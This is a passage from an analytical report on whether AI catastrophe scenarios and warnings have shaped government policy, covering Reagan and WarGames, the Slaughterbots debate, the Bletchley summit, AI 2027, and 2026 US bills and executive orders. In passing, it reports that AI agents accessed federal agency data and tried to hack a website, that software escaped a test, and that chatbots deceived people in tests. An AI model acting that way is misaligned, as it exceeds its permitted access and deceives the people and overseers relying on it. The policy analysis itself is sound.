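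OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price in September 2026, so researchers would have to use their private funding rounds, which are infrequent and take time to negotiate. Investors' records, such as memos, would help more because they could show whether anyone cited the danger of AI as a reason to buy. The September episode is a poor test even for listed companies, because OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. Anyone who traded AI shares that week could have been reacting to either event.

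## Have catastrophe scenarios changed what governments do?

Governments leave better records than investors do, because officials sign directives, give speeches and draft bills. These records can show that an official knew of a catastrophe scenario or cited one, but that doesn't prove the scenario changed anything. Showing that it did requires some sign that the official acted differently because of it, such as asking a question that led to a new policy. Politicians also like to mention a film or a famous warning after they have made up their minds, because it makes a dull policy easier to explain.

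### Two presidents and two films

In *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that weekend. A few days later, in a meeting about missiles, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan traces National Security Decision Directive 145, a computer-security policy that Reagan signed 15 months after seeing the film, to that question.

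This is unusually strong evidence that the film influenced policy. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation had warned about the same weakness in 1967, with far less effect. Ware also advised the film's screenwriters, which helps explain why the break-in was fairly realistic.

The directive gave the National Security Agency the job of protecting government computers and communications from spies and intruders. It didn't deal with computers that start wars. Congress thought the directive gave the agency too much power over civilian computers, and took much of that power back in 1987. A House committee also cited *WarGames* in its 1984 report on a computer crime bill, as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. So the film's influence came from its accurate portrayal of how outsiders could get into computers.

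Joe Biden is a weaker example. In 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that October he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't been worried before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. But the White House had announced on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in the US, that it was preparing an order. Reed also said that faked pictures of Biden and voice-cloning software had alarmed the president. The film may have made Biden more worried, but nothing on record suggests the order would have been different without it.

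### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute released a short film called *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. They showed it in Geneva, where diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the target's skull. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end and says the film shows the results of combining and miniaturising existing technologies.

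Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studied autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, replied that December in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could put a small charge and face recognition on a small drone. He objected to four other things the film assumed:

- that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction
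- that there would be no effective defence against them
- that governments couldn't keep military weapons away from terrorists
- that terrorists could organise attacks on that scale

Scharre's best-known point was that small drones can be defended against. Armies were already working on ways to jam, hack, net and shoot them down, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, bigger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones in, but he answered that defenders could add more layers. Wire is cheap, so he expected defence to cost less than attack. People wouldn't put it up to guard against a rare attack with home-made drones, but they would if an enemy country built hundreds of thousands of drones.

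Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They said the weapon's components already existed, so building it would take engineering rather than new discoveries. They were much less confident than Scharre that defences would work. They also thought a treaty could do some good even if it couldn't stop an amateur from building a few drones, because killing on the film's scale would require factories, which governments can control.

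Events have supported parts of both arguments. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small piloted attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Industry can therefore make small armed drones by the million, as Russell and his co-authors feared. But most of these drones attack soldiers and vehicles, and Scharre had doubted only that governments would mass-produce such weapons to massacre civilians.

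Scharre was right that people would find countermeasures. Both armies in Ukraine hang nets over roads, fit cages to vehicles and jam radio signals. But drone makers responded to jamming with fibre-optic cables and with software that keeps a drone on its target after the signal drops. The nets also haven't protected everyone. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians in and around Kherson since July 2024. The attacks resembled the film in their cruelty but less in their technology, because human operators chose the victims while watching through the drones' cameras.

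There is less evidence on drones that choose their own targets. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that the drone had killed anyone that way. By the end of 2025, there was no confirmed case of a drone swarm hunting down particular people by their faces.

The film's effect on the Geneva talks is hard to find. Governments had agreed to set up the expert group in December 2016, almost a year before the film came out, and campaigners had been calling for a ban since 2013. Some diplomats certainly saw the film, but the principles governments adopted in 2019 are general, and one warns against treating autonomous weapons as if they were human. The UN General Assembly has since voted by large majorities to continue work on the subject, but there was still no binding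 treaty by the end of 2025. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, the "killer robots" label made no significant difference to public opinion.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

British policy in 2023 is the clearest modern case of a catastrophe warning affecting a government. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said publicly that the government was looking at it very carefully. About a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech that October, he cited the statement and said humanity might even lose control of AI completely, but that people didn't need to lose sleep over this yet.

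Sunak cited the warning and then took a new step by holding the summit. The timing doesn't prove that the statement led to it, because he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before, and Britain also wanted a leading role in AI. But those executives had been giving him much the same warning, so the general idea influenced him even if the statement didn't.

At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Before the summit, the Government Office for Science had written five scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which people struggle to control advanced AI to one called "AI Disappoints". Publishing several scenarios made any one of them harder to mistake for a forecast.

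The most lasting result was an AI Safety Institute, which tests models that companies have already built. In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the government's attention was shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes safety. It judged that fears of an existential threat to humanity were exaggerated, and thought such risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to appear within ten. It said these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, and wanted the government to do more for writers and artists whose work AI companies had used without permission.

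That is the distraction hypothesis applied to a government. But slow progress on copyright doesn't show that the summit caused the delay, because copyright reform sets two powerful industries against each other and would have been slow anyway.

### What do policy documents imagine?

Researchers who study policy documents often argue that stories about AI's future shape what governments do. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three stories: that AI may kill everyone, that it will bring abundance if governments leave it alone, and that its real harms are already happening, such as surveillance and bias. They argue that each story narrows the options policymakers consider. Their evidence is one text from each camp, written by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and the research institute DAIR. Reading these texts is a good way to learn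 what each camp believes, but it can't show that the texts influenced any official.

Two earlier studies that they summarise deal more directly with government. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments that believe this may invest in AI rather than fear it. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that different groups disagreed about what AI is and how far the law should guide it.

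Much of the AI Act is, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, a law about present harms, informed by the critics of catastrophe talk. But the final text also has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The makers of these models have to test them and report serious incidents. The law's preamble includes difficulties in controlling such models among the possible risks.

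Catastrophe scenarios have had little visible influence at the World Health Organization. For *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) read all eight of the WHO's reports on future technologies from 2021 to 2024 and sorted what they said about AI. "Strong" narratives described human-like or superintelligent machines, existential danger or sweeping change, while "weak" ones described particular uses in particular places. The strong narratives were rare and appeared only in the introductions, where the WHO used them to explain why the exercise was urgent. The rest of each report dealt with matters such as poor data, bias and missing infrastructure. The finding may not hold for other bodies, since a health agency may be more practical than most and half of these reports date from 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. But Reagan's directive came about in a similar way, after a dramatic story drew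 attention to a much more ordinary problem.

### A vice-president who read *AI 2027*

In May 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a forecast published within the previous seven weeks, and that he worried about the subject. But when Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and end up in control.

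Vance's answer resembles the reasoning of the committee members in the story who vote to keep using Agent-4. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presumably hoped readers would see where that reasoning leads, but a reader can just as easily conclude that America has to win the race.

There is no sign that the scenario changed Vance's policy. In Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told other governments that worrying about safety wouldn't win the AI future. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance was still promoting the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them in September 2026.

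### Congress after the September warnings

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of the September 2026 warnings by Jacob Coxon and his former colleagues, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats. Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Democratic senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. But one senior Democrat said privately of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the person who makes them.

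These members cited the warnings, but many already had plans to promote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's catastrophic risks (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). He was working with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that built on one from the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Negotiators wanted the bill to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

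The people who decide what Congress votes on were not persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax". The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the November election.

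Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went further than anyone else, publishing a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders promised the bill within days of Coxon's post, so the warnings may well have influenced its timing. But he had already called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, so Coxon's post wasn't what persuaded him that AI companies should slow down.

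By December there were stronger signs of change. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) credit politicians with turning vague calls for action into detailed bills within a few months. They describe three serious proposals, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would set up a regulator to have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law, and only SAFE AI had a Republican sponsor.

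The president's position had also shifted in practice. In September, Trump claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In early October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December, the force had told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

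### Was the superintelligence dialogue about superintelligence?

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks by November, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name comes from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations "makes it sound fake", so it is not evidence that the two governments had begun planning for superintelligence.

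*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts of the agreement, which match almost word for word except that the Americans write "SI" where the Chinese write "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't mention superintelligence. Both governments said they would discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel might be useful in a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, but it would be just as useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers next week.

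Trump then made the name official. The White House announced on 29 September that he had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies are to prefer "super intelligence" in their documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). A federal leaflet might now call a chatbot that answers tax questions "super intelligence", the term that researchers use for a machine nobody has built. Critics say that catastrophe scenarios blur the distinction between existing AI and superintelligence. Trump's order blurs it too, although he called the warnings in those scenarios a hoax.

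When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

### Were officials responding to warnings or to break-ins?

As with public opinion, the influence of the September warnings on officials is hard to isolate, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed real attacks by AI systems. Nextgov, a news site about federal technology, reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data at two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Officials might want new rules after such attacks whether or not they had heard of Coxon.

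The timing suggests that the warnings, rather than the break-ins, triggered the first burst of statements. Some of the break-ins had been public for weeks, and dozens of members of Congress spoke up only after Coxon's post. But Congress is usually away in August, which may explain the delay, and the break-ins probably made the warnings more believable. The influence of warnings is easier to see in 2023, because there had been no comparable incidents when Sunak planned his summit.

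Politicians' reasons were also mixed. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders arguing that companies shouldn't build more advanced products if their leaders admit they are losing control. His argument relies on what insiders say, but it would have been much weaker without the break-ins. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, which either the incidents or the warnings could justify.

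The content of the proposals is better evidence of whether the scenarios influenced them. An off switch, a channel for reporting incidents and outside auditors are sensible responses to software that has already escaped from a test. Neither a ban on superintelligence nor a limit on how fast AI may improve addresses any incident so far. Both ideas come from predictions about an intelligence explosion, which the scenarios helped to popularise.

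### Do the resulting rules regulate imaginary machines?

If catastrophe scenarios misdirect lawmakers, we should expect lawmakers to regulate hypothetical machines and neglect existing ones. The table shows what the main American rules and proposals would regulate. It includes SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

| Rule or proposal | What it regulates | Does it reach the AI of 2026? |
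|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023, revoked in 2025) | Reports of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | It would have |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports from leading developers | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Government tests, including for loss of control | Yes |
| Bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | An off switch in powerful models, and federal power to order a shutdown | Yes |
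| SAFE AI draft | Government testers inside companies, safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Yes, though the limits mainly concern future systems |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development, until safety rules exist | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity | No |

Most of these rules require companies to test their models, report the results and be able to stop the models. Such requirements make sense whether the danger is a superintelligence or an AI agent that breaks into a company by accident. No model released while Biden's order was in force is known to have crossed its main threshold. Grok-3, released a month after Trump revoked the order, probably did. Setting a threshold slightly above existing models is a reasonable way to prepare for the next ones.

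The superintelligence ban comes closest to what critics describe. Nobody can safely test whether a machine is capable of destroying humanity, so a regulator would have to judge from earlier signs. Sanders and Casar seem to recognise this, because their bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people or modifying their own functions. But a program that bluffs at poker deceives people, and several existing chatbots have done so in tests. Unless the bill defines deception carefully, it could ban harmless software that people already use.

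SAFE AI's limits on pace are easier to defend. The bill would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight, which could in effect stop companies from fully automating AI research. No company is known to have done that yet, but METR's estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research suggests the limits address more than a fictional scenario. A practical weakness is that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, by which time an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027* would be over.

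Laws about catastrophe could still harm people by displacing other laws. The original version of the FRONTIER bill, by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would have required companies to publish plans for catastrophic risks, but it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws too. If those laws had dealt with present harms, Congress would have replaced existing protections with a rule about rarer dangers. This form of the distraction hypothesis is more concrete than the idea that catastrophe scenarios compete with present harms for readers' concern. But industry has its own reasons for wanting a single federal rule, and the override made the FRONTIER bill unpopular with some AI safety advocates. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws.
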